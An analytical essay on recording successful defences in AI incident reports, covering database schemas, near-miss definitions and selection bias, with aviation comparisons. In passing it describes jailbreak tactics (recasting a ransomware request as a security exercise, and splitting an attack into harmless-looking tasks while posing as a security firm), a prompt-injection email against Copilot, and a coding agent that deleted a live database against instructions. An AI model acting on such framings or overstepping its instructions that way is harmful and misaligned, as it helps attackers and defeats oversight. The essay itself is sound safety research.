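# Recording Successful Defenses in AI Incident Reports

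## Incidents, near misses and safeguards that hold

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as a chatbot helping a fraudster empty a company's bank account or a coding assistant deleting the code it was meant to improve. An incident report describes one such event for someone who can act on it, usually the developer, a regulator or an independent archive. An incident database gathers these reports in a common format so that readers can search and compare them. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known, began from a complaint in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because the AI industry, unlike aviation, had no collective memory of its failures. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the database is intended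 for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who could avoid repeating a failure if they knew about it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident information: preventing repeats, discovering new risks, helping insurers estimate risk, and evaluating safety measures. It also separates two goals, learning from events and holding somebody accountable for them, and finds that few reporting systems achieve both. People who fear a fine tend not to volunteer reports to the body that can impose it.

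Most collections of AI incidents include events because they caused harm or came close to it. Aviation and health care also keep some records of what prevented or limited harm. Under the proposal, AI incident records would do the same.

### Safeguards in layers

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter, a limit on a system's permissions, a monitor or a human check. Aviation and engineering sources usually call it a barrier. No single safeguard for AI is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore use defence-in-depth, which means layering several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm.

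Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that would lock a small medical clinic's files until the clinic pays a ransom. The first layer of defense is the model's training, and the model refuses. The person tries again, describing the program as a security exercise for the clinic's staff, and this time the model writes it. An output filter, separate software that reads the answer before the user sees it, recognises ransomware and withholds the answer. Account monitoring, which looks across conversations, flags the repeated attempt. An employee of the developer then reads the flagged conversations and closes the account.

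The refusal worked once and failed once. The filter was the stopping barrier, the safeguard that kept the event from escalating further. If the filter had also missed the program, the monitor and the employee could not have retrieved it, but they might have closed the account before the person got help using it. That would still count as a successful defense, because the term also covers safeguards that limit the effect of a real threat or error without stopping it.

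Layered safeguards work as intended only if the layers are independent. If the filter and the monitor rely on the same classifier, one clever phrasing may defeat both, and the developer has fewer independent layers than the design suggests. Human review can also be weaker than it looks. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can keep a person in the loop on paper while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene.

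Real systems have a similar structure to the invented one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities: refusals learned in training, system-level classifiers, later detection and disruption of threats, and stricter refusals for accounts the company judges to be higher risk. On the company's cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are useful, but they are not records of successful defenses, because a successful defense requires a real threat or error and the tests do not show what happened when real attackers tried to misuse the model.

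A successful defense also requires that the safeguard stopped the right thing. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. A log of blocked requests could therefore contain many successful defenses, many false alarms, or an unsorted mix of both.

### Luck and defense

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or by chance. In Wei and Heim's terms, a hazard is a flaw in a system, a situation arises when that flaw meets the outside world, and the result may be a near miss or an event with actual harm. They call both outcomes incidents. Near misses seem to be far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents led to no harm and fewer than 1% to major harm. They also give an estimate that near misses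 occur up to 300 times as often as harm, while the Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004) puts the ratio at between 7 and 100. Such figures probably vary a lot because they depend on what people count and report.

Definitions of a near miss differ on the role of luck. In the Institute of Medicine's definition, a patient escapes harm through "chance, prevention, or mitigation". PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, quotes a narrower definition in which only chance spares the patient, but its own explanation also includes early detection. Its example shows why chance and detection are hard to separate. A nurse gives one patient's pills to the other patient in a shared room, who sees that they are not his, does not take them, and tells the nurse.

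No procedure in the story assigned the patient the job of checking, and a confused patient might have swallowed the pills. But the outcome was more than luck, because he noticed the mistake and corrected it. A model by the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf, which the Institute of Medicine uses, covers such cases. An initial failure creates a dangerous situation, and the official barriers, such as a double-check, fail to deal with it. Then, in the step van der Schaaf calls recovery, an informal set of mostly human barriers detects, understands and corrects the problem.

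An event can end harmlessly because a planned safeguard stopped it, because somebody improvised, or because the harm happened not to follow even though nothing intervened. Taken strictly, the model describes near misses that have already got past the official barriers. An event stopped by an AI output filter working as intended would not fit the model very well, although it would count as a near miss under the Institute of Medicine's broader definition.

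Pilots also report incidents that ended harmlessly by luck. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes once clipping the corner of a restricted block of airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished permission to enter from an instruction to stay out. The incident had no consequences, and he mentions no safeguard. He still reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs, because the same confusion could recur in worse conditions.

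In a lucky version of the ransomware example, the filter misses the program and the person receives it, but a bug keeps it from running. The clinic keeps its files, just as it does when the filter works, so a database that records only outcomes would give the two events the same entry. But two safeguards failed in the lucky version, whereas a safeguard stopped a real attack in the other. Anyone deciding how far to trust the filter should draw opposite conclusions from the two events.

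It is not always easy to tell whether a safeguard that worked also prevented harm. If a filter blocks a program that would never have run, the filter did its job but may not have prevented any harm. Reporters can observe that the filter blocked the answer, but saying that it "saved the clinic" requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

The wider case for studying success comes largely from Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher in Denmark. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, uses the name Safety-I for the familiar view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. Under this view, people look for failures, find their causes, and then remove the causes or add barriers. Safety-II defines safety as a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that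 as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 times, Safety-I covers only the failure, while Safety-II also covers the 9,999 successes. The white paper argues that people keep adjusting their work to conditions that procedures don't fully cover, and that these everyday adjustments lead to both good and bad outcomes. It presents the two views as complementary, though other safety researchers dispute how much Safety-II adds.

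We think it is wrong, or at least hasty, to classify every record of success as Safety-II. Adding barriers is a Safety-I remedy, and a record that a filter "held" or "failed" treats the filter as a component with two states. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that way of thinking for technology but reject it for people and organisations. They mainly want to understand ordinary work, most of which never sets off a barrier.

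### Four versions of the proposal

"Record what worked as well as what failed" has at least four possible meanings. They would produce quite different records of the original ransomware attempt, in which the filter withheld the program.

| Kind of record | What it would hold about the attempt |
|---|---|
| Failure-only database | Probably nothing, since the clinic came to no harm |
| Database that admits near misses | An entry: a user sought ransomware; no harm followed |
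| Database with safeguard fields | The same entry, plus: refusal held, then failed; filter held and was the stopping barrier; monitor flagged the account; reviewer closed it |
| Count of all demands | Two demands on the refusal, one of them a failure; one demand on the filter, no failure; and so on, added to the month's totals |
| Good-care records | Perhaps nothing about this attempt, but a reviewer's account of how the team handles flagged accounts well |

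Accepting reports of near misses is the most familiar of these ideas. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that AI developers should report near misses so that others could learn how a serious incident was prevented. He proposed aviation's voluntary, non-punitive schemes as a guide. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, while the European Union's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

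Recording near misses would mainly provide more reports to learn from. The Institute of Medicine observes that serious harm is rare in any one hospital department, and near misses let staff see patterns much sooner. This relies on near misses having the same causes as real harm, which the Institute judged plausible but not firmly established in health care in its 2004 review. The number of reports could also become a problem. Read literally, the definition of a near miss covers every harmful request that a chatbot refuses, and Wei and Heim warn that too low a reporting threshold can swamp the system. A near-miss scheme for AI would have to select which cases to record, and its entries would not show whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm unless reporters were asked.

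Safeguard fields would record whether each safeguard in the path of an event was present, whether the threat reached it, and whether it failed, held or limited the damage. Every record would include these fields, even records of serious harm, because a safeguard can partly succeed in a bad event. For example, a monitor might cut off a data leak after ten minutes when the leak could have run all night. The Institute of Medicine suggests a similar comparison for hospitals, in which analysts classify recoveries that came too late or were too weak in the same way as those that succeeded, and look for what made the difference. The fields cannot capture events that never enter the database, which may happen when a model refuses a request and the person gives up.

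Counting demands deals with that gap. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard was needed, whether or not it worked, and the probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails. Suppose that a database holds five cases in which a filter missed ransomware. The filter failed 10% of the time if it faced 50 such attempts in all, but 0.01% of the time if it faced 50,000, and the five records would look the same in both cases. The counts would have to come mostly from automatic logs, because writing 50,000 reports is impractical, and somebody would have to separate real threats from false alarms and find the misses that nobody noticed. Counts also omit most of the detail about each incident, so they can show how often a filter failed but generally not why.

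Good-care records come from hospitals and are the closest of the four to Safety-II. *Application of Safety-II Principles* (Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane, 2024) describes two examples. In an exercise called One Safe Act at the University of Pennsylvania, staff who work around surgery were asked to name one safe thing they did in their daily practice. New York Health and Hospitals uses "success cause analysis", which applies the methods of an accident investigation to cases that turned out well. An AI developer could ask its reviewers similar questions, such as how they recognise a dangerous request that the software has scored as harmless. These reports might teach other teams a good deal about how the work gets done, but they need not involve a threat, so they may not show whether a particular safeguard would stop one.

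Someone could favour one of these versions and reject another. A regulator might want demand counts from a large developer but not need good-care records, while a small company that wants to improve its review team might prefer the reverse. The open questions are which of these records, if any, AI incident databases should collect and reporting laws should require, and how much anyone could safely conclude from them about whether a safeguard works.

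## What AI incident records say about safeguards today

AI incident databases mostly describe the type and severity of harm, who suffered it, and which technical fault may have caused it. They contain little about the safeguards that were in place. Among the main schemas (the lists of fields that every record in a collection follows), only that of the Agent Incident Registry, released in September 2026, has a clear place to record that a safeguard worked. That place is blank in most entries because the public sources don't include that information.

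An editor can add a missing field in an afternoon, but someone who knows what the safeguard did still has to supply the information.

### The AI Incident Database and its taxonomies

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses and links each incident to public reports, mostly news articles. Annotators can then label the incident using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. The database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

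Some of the most detailed labels come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows how annotators classified 100 incidents using an early version of these labels. In the field "Harm nearly missed?", they marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

That field's one-line definition only repeats the choice between harm and a near miss. Readers cannot learn whether a safeguard, improvisation or luck prevented harm in the 15 near misses, or whether a safeguard limited the damage in the 41 harmful incidents. In the 44 unclear cases, annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred, let alone what might have prevented it. This is probably due in part to the kind of harm involved, since CSET's annotators later reported that they disagreed more often about harms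 such as bias or distress than about injuries.

Two other fields in the early version touch on safeguards indirectly. Annotators could attribute an incident to a failure of "assurance", meaning that nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran, and they did so for 16 incidents. This is the closest label to one for a failed safeguard, and it has no counterpart for monitoring that worked. The severity scale gives harm and near harm the same grade. "Severe" covers both people who were gravely injured and people who almost were, so the grade would not change if a safeguard turned a fatal accident into a narrow escape.

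CSET's next version, set out in *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), more carefully defines a near miss as a case in which harm would have occurred but for "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention". CSET gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, the event is harm. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is only a "harm issue", CSET's term for a problem that could plausibly cause harm later.

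Read strictly, the word "atypical" excludes the routine successes of safeguards. If a safety driver sees the red light and brakes, as the job requires, the event is not a near miss, because it involved neither luck nor an atypical intervention. The same goes for an output filter that withholds a ransomware program as its designers intended. CSET may not have meant to exclude such cases, but its wording favours unplanned escapes over safeguards that worked as planned.

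CSET also separates actual harm from near misses only when the harm is tangible, meaning injury, financial loss or physical damage. It decided not to do this for discrimination, harmful content and violations of rights, because news reports seldom contain enough detail. So a filter that blocks many hateful messages does not count as a near miss, however "atypical" is interpreted.

The later version does record one safeguard, human oversight. In the field list on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators choose whether a system runs with no human watching, lets a person observe and override it in real time, or only advises a person who then decides. A record can therefore show that a person was in a position to intervene, but it has no field for whether that person noticed the problem, tried to stop it or succeeded.

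Even these labels cover only a minority of the collection. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The database had passed 1,200 incidents when CSET wrote *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* in 2025.

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents a second taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), for working out technical causes. Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, so annotators identify what the system was for, look up similar past incidents, and use expert knowledge to infer how it was built and what probably went wrong. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the text that supports it. In an early trial on about 12% of the database, the labels were split roughly evenly between "known" and "potential".

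On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failures are "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, and "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. Some of these presumably involve a missing or failed safeguard, but the taxonomy classifies them as system faults and has no category for anything that worked. Its failures are marked "known" or "potential", and the same markers would work well for safeguards, since outsiders usually have to guess about those too.

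Researchers at MIT relabel the same incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. They record whether a human or an AI caused each event, whether it was intentional, whether it happened before or after deployment, and its area of risk. They also score the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Many of the intentional cases probably involve people misusing an AI system, and some of those people must have got past a refusal or a filter. The labels do not distinguish them from people who met neither.

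### Other schemas and proposed forms

AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents, broadly defines incidents to include events that "potentially" cause harm. Its fields cover the system, its purpose, its developer and deployer, the ethical issues, the harms, the consequences, and how people responded afterwards.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common AI incident reporting form for governments. It defines an incident as an event that led to harm, and a hazard as one that "could plausibly lead" to harm. A near miss would count as a hazard, as would a flaw that has not yet endangered anyone.

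Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose the fields in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* by collecting 88 candidate criteria from four existing sources and cutting them to 29, seven of them mandatory. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the sources or supplied essential details that the others missed. The sources were the AI Incident Database and three from the OECD: its news-based AI Incidents Monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. A question about which safeguards held was unlikely to appear in three of these, so it could realistically have been included only for supplying essential details.

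Perset and colleagues sorted the candidates into eight groups, none of which is about safeguards. The groups cover basic facts (such as dates), the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, the task, and other information, including actions that the parties reported. The framework covers causes in more detail than most. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters can name overreliance, misuse or human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the system. A reporter could record a failed safeguard under one of these causes. Perset and colleagues add that some countries may want extra guidelines for collecting information about mitigations from people with privileged access. That is sensible, because a member of the public who reports a harmful chatbot answer does not know which filters it passed through.

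CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes what a mandatory reporting system should collect. It defines incidents more broadly than usual to include near misses, and would require reports of them. The main components of a report would be the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Safeguards are not a main component, although the technical data would include documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's protections. Those documents describe a safeguard as designed, so a reader would still need to know how it performed during the incident. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate incidents and uncover what reporters could not see at first. That agency might be better able than the reporter to establish which safeguards the incident had tested.

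The template by Sidhu and colleagues, published in July 2026, has a free-text box headed "Known limitations or safety measures" for describing any limitations, safeguards or mitigations relevant to the incident. A reporter could fill the box with a limitation and never mention a safeguard, or write "output filter" without saying whether the filter failed, worked or never received the request. The box also lacks the asterisk that seems to mark required fields. The template has a checklist of suspected contributing factors, from data issues to gaps in governance, but no similar list of factors that limited the harm.

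The same template would be awkward for near misses. Its starred fields include who was affected, how, and what type of harm occurred, and the list of harm types has no "none" option. Sidhu and colleagues treat the status of near misses as an open problem, so they may have left this unresolved on purpose.

Their template also records the time of detection but not who or what detected the incident, which would be useful to know. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A single field recording who or what reported each incident was enough to show roughly how often monitoring came first, though the figure leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Their separate monitoring guidelines advise organisations to record their numbers of false alarms and missed detections,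 but the reporting template has no place for those numbers.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, systems that act through tools and accounts instead of only producing text. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including news, court records, security advisories and companies' threat reports. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record describes any guardrail (their word for a safeguard), whether the event bypassed it, and how the owner fixed the problem. They sort the guardrails into eleven kinds, and when a source doesn't mention a guardrail, they record "unknown" instead of assuming that none existed.

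This is close to what a record of successful defenses needs, because it separates what was in place before the incident from what changed afterward and allows "not bypassed" as an answer. But in 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources gave no outcome for the safeguards. Kumar and colleagues observe that controls that hold are "seldom reported", and they leave safeguard outcomes out of their statistics.

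The registry also shows how few of the records could describe a successful defense in the first place. Kumar and colleagues separate real attacks and spontaneous failures from weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated:

| How the event came to light | Records | Real harm | No real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
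| Weakness disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |

Most of the harmless records come from researchers. One describes a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. No customer is known to have been harmed, but the demonstration worked, so the lack of harm doesn't show that a safeguard held. Any defense that prevented all harm from a real threat would have to be among the 18 attacks and 5 failures in the last column, and some of those may have been harmless by luck. The harmful records might include partial defenses, but they also include clear failures, such as the coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

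The registry does not establish that a human approval step prevents harm. Among incidents in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 approval records are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, in which harm is rare for any kind of agent. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to credit the approval step for the difference, even though their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

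The table below compares the schemas. "No" means the schema has no field for that information, although a news article attached to a record may mention it.

| Schema | Near misses admitted | Safeguards present | Safeguards that failed | Safeguards that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database with CSET labels | Yes; defined for tangible harm only in the later version | Human oversight only | Partly, as "assurance" failures in the early version | No |
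| AI Incident Database with GMF labels | Yes | No | Only as technical faults of the system | No |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Yes, as in the AI Incident Database | No | No | No |
| AIAAIC | Yes, as potential harm | No | No | No |
| OECD framework | Yes, as hazards | No group of criteria for them | Possible under causes | No group of criteria for them |
| CSET's 2025 proposal | Yes | Through technical documents | Not a main component | Not a main component |
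| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Unclear; starred fields assume harm | One free-text box, shared with limitations | Same box, or under contributing factors | Same box, if the reporter thinks of it |
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "bypassed" | Yes, but sources are silent on outcomes in 80% of records |

### Mitigations adopted after the event

A large study from March 2026, *When AI Fails, What Works?*, seems from its title to fill this gap. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They told the language model GPT-5-mini to list the mitigation actions each article described and not to infer anything the text did not state. About 6,900 articles, or 71%, mentioned at least one such action.

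The researchers then sorted the actions using an MIT taxonomy of risk mitigations. Many actions did not fit, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and "avoidance and denial". The model assigned 23,994 labels, about 40% of them from the new categories. The researchers checked the work by reading random samples, including 300 labeled texts. They also tried changing the model's instructions, which shifted each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

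Nearly all the mitigations that Popchanovska and colleagues describe came after the incident. Their main example is an article about disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app. The mitigations they extracted from it include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and an end to advertising on more than 3.5 million videos. Other mitigations include lawsuits, fines and product withdrawals. The researchers call their approach retrospective and refer to measures taken in response to incidents.

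A few extracted actions might describe safeguards that already existed. In the same example, YouTube said it acts quickly whenever it discovers inappropriate content, which sounds like a standing practice. If so, the practice did not keep the videos out of the app. The labels do not record timing, so separating such cases from the rest requires rereading the articles.

The study also does not establish what works, because Popchanovska and colleagues counted what companies, courts and governments did without measuring whether the harm stopped or came back. One of their new "mitigation" categories covers companies that deny responsibility, although they acknowledge that denial serves to limit liability instead of correcting the harm. The data are useful for studying how institutions react to AI failures but would be a poor guide to which safeguard to install.

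### Companies' reports of disrupted misuse

The companies that run AI models know far more about their safeguards than journalists do. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six explicitly describe monitoring what their models produce, and the other five refer to it more vaguely. Several also keep logs of requests. Most of this information stays inside the companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse that they detected and shut down. These accounts are the closest thing to published records of successful defenses against real attackers.

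AI incident records can be quite detailed. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

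Labeling this episode a success or a failure would leave out how each safeguard performed. The model's training failed to stop the attack, and monitoring then caught it late and limited it. Luck also helped, because Claude sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work. A reader can piece this together from Anthropic's narrative, but the company did not report on each safeguard separately, and another company's account might omit the safeguard that failed.

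The companies choose which cases to publish. They have good reasons to hold some back, such as a continuing investigation or a detection method that attackers could learn to avoid. They also have a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders cannot check how typical the published cases are. Anthropic's account is fairly candid about what went wrong, so the companies are not simply picking flattering stories, but they may still favour novel or dramatic cases over more representative routine ones.

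Neither company's case reports give a failure rate for a safeguard. OpenAI stated in its October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network might be a handful of accounts or a large operation, and the total excludes networks OpenAI never found. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it bans or requests it blocks, but it cannot simply look up how many attackers it missed.

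These reports also tend to leave out the safeguards that act first. Investigators write up a case when someone has used a model persistently enough to leave evidence, so a refusal that makes someone give up at once is unlikely to become a case study.

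## Why records of failure alone cannot show which safeguards work

If investigators filled in every blank safeguard field in an incident database, readers could see how often an output filter was in place when harm occurred. They still could not tell whether the filter was effective, because the database would include only the attacks that got through. This is selection bias, where the way events are collected distorts what the collection seems to show.

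Someone deciding whether to install a filter needs to know how often an attack on a filtered system ends in harm. The database instead gives the share of harmful events in which a filter was present, which can be a very different number.

### A filter that looks useless

In a hypothetical year, AI systems face 10,000 attacks. Of these, 9,500 hit systems with a filter that misses 5% of attacks, and 500 hit systems without a filter, where 60% of attacks succeed.

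| | Attacks | Harms | Share of attacks that cause harm | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 9,500 | 475 | 5% | 61% |
| Without filter | 500 | 300 | 60% | 39% |
| Total | 10,000 | 775 | 7.75% | 100% |

The filter cuts the risk from 60% to 5%, but a failure-only database would not show this. It would contain only the 775 harms in the table. Its readers would see the filter in 61% of incidents and might conclude that filters do little. The filter appears in most of the harms because nearly all the systems that attackers tried had it.

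Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, links the two figures:

P(harm | filter) = P(filter | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(filter)

0.05 = 0.613 × 0.0775 ÷ 0.95

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of harm given that an attack hits a filtered system. The database supplies only the 0.613. The other two inputs, the share of all attacks that cause harm and the share that hit filtered systems, require some knowledge of the attacks that did no harm.

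Comparing filtered with unfiltered systems is a little easier, because P(harm) cancels out. The harms split 475 to 300, or 1.58 to 1, and the attacks split 19 to 1. Dividing 1.58 by 19 gives one-twelfth, the risk with the filter relative to the risk without it. The 19 is the exposure, meaning how the attacks fell across the two kinds of system. Without it, the 61% is compatible with almost any verdict on the filter:

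| Share of attacks that hit filtered systems | Risk with the filter, relative to no filter |
|---|---|
| 95% | One-twelfth |
| 61% | About the same |
| 40% | 2.4 times as high |

Even a rough estimate of exposure would help a lot. If a survey showed that at least 90% of attacks hit filtered systems, the filter would have to cut the risk at least 5.7-fold to produce the same 61%. Researchers would also need a count of the attacks to work out the filter's own failure rate, not just how it compares with no filter.

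The share of harms that occur in systems with the filter can also mislead over time. If every system in the example installed the filter, harms would fall from 775 to 500, but anyone tracking only the database would see the filter's share of incidents rise from 61% to 100%.

The example assumes that attacks on the two kinds of system are equally dangerous and that every harm gets reported. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Skilled attackers may prefer well-protected systems because those guard more valuable things, which would make the filter look worse than it is. Journalists may also find a defeated filter more newsworthy than a missing one, and then even the 61% would be wrong.

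### Wald's bombers

The usual example of this problem is a popular story from the Second World War. The US military plots the bullet holes on bombers returning from missions and plans to add armor where the holes are most concentrated. The statistician Abraham Wald objects that the armor should go where the returning planes have no holes, because planes hit there never came back. Judging from the survivors alone, as the military does in this story, is called survivorship bias.

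The story is only partly documented. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda are very technical and give no advice about armor. But W. Allen Wallis, a wartime colleague, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised methods to estimate which parts were actually vulnerable. So the core of the story is probably right, even if the dramatic confrontation was invented.

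Wald's memoranda were published long after his death as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In one hypothetical example, 400 planes leave and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that enemy fire downed all 41 missing planes, so 160 of the 400 must have been hit at least once.

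He also assumes that each hit is as dangerous as the last, and calls the chance of surviving one hit q. A plane survives two hits with probability q², so the 29 planes that came back with two hits represent 29/q² planes that took two. The estimates for one, two, three and four hits have to add up to 160:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

This gives a q of about 0.85, so a single hit downs a plane about 15% of the time.

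Wald can then estimate how dangerous a hit is to each part of the plane. The engines make up 27% of the area facing the enemy, so they should receive about 27% of the hits, but they account for only 19% of the hits on returning planes. Multiplying the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by 0.193/0.269 gives a 61% chance of surviving an engine hit. An engine hit downs the plane 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit.

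The reasoning is the same as in the filter example. Each part's surface area indicates its exposure, and comparing that exposure with the observed hits shows which parts are weak.

But a failure-only incident database has the opposite half of the data. It contains the losses and leaves out the attacks that safeguards stopped, whereas Wald saw the planes that survived and had to infer what happened to the rest. He could conclude from the few engine hits on returning planes that engine hits were deadly, but few incidents involving a particular AI safeguard could mean either that it works very well or that hardly anyone uses it.

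Wald knew that 400 planes had left, but nobody has a comparable count of attacks on AI systems.

### Pilots and the case for removing them

This can affect real decisions, for example in aviation. Analysts have implicated human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, and some people take this as a reason to remove humans. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), gives the example of Uber, which identified pilot error as a leading cause of fatalities when planning its urban air taxis and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

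Pilots are on board every airline flight, so they are present in every airline accident, just as a filter that everyone has installed would be present in every incident. The share of accidents involving pilot error cannot show how many more or fewer accidents there would be without pilots. Holbrook and colleagues argue that any safety estimate for an autonomous aircraft is incomplete if it ignores what pilots do on flights that end well.

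*Learning from what goes well* (Barshi, 2023), a NASA presentation, uses a thought experiment to suggest how much is missing from records of failure. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, with 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those, it contributed to 310 accidents. Pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on an estimated 20% of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights over the same period. *The Important Data You Don't See* (ALPA, 2024), an article by a NASA team in the pilots' union magazine, repeats the calculation and arrives at more than 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

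That number is a good indication of how much accident files omit, but it doesn't reliably show how many accidents pilots prevent. Some of the malfunctions were presumably minor, and automation might have handled others. Barshi also questions the inputs, arguing that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. Later accounts tend to leave out these cautions. According to an opinion piece, Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, the calculation led to an estimate that pilots "kept flights safe from aircraft malfunctions nearly 49 million times". A decision about removing pilots depends on what would have happened on those flights without a pilot, which nobody knows.

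The 20% figure comes from a 2013 report by a working group of industry and the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The group had data from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned, and almost 60% involved adverse weather. The group warned against estimating frequencies from pilots' voluntary incident reports, because nobody knows how often pilots choose to file one. The observers' data are better for this purpose because flights were included whether or not anything went wrong.

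A project run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used simulator experiments, surveys and workshops to study whether one pilot could safely fly alone during cruise. Its report, covered in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two. The concerns included fatigue, a pilot becoming incapacitated, and the loss of cross-checks between the two pilots. This does not prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. But simulator experiments can at least compare the two arrangements directly, which accident reports from two-pilot flights cannot do, however many there are.

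Accident data also accumulate slowly. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident per ten million flights, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show up in the statistics. By then so much else has changed that it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. AI incidents are more common than fatal airline crashes, but AI systems change much faster than airliners, so analysts may have the same difficulty.

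### Adding a comparison group

Researchers in other fields often have to start from a list of bad outcomes, and some of their methods could make AI incident data somewhat more useful.

Epidemiologists use case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people from the same population who do not (the controls) to see how often each group was exposed to a suspected cause. For the filter, the cases would be the 775 harms. A developer could draw a random sample of 1,000 from all 10,000 attacks, without having to examine the other 9,000. About 950 of the sampled attacks would have hit filtered systems and 50 unfiltered ones. This recovers the 19 to 1 ratio of filtered to unfiltered attacks, and therefore the twelvefold reduction in risk.

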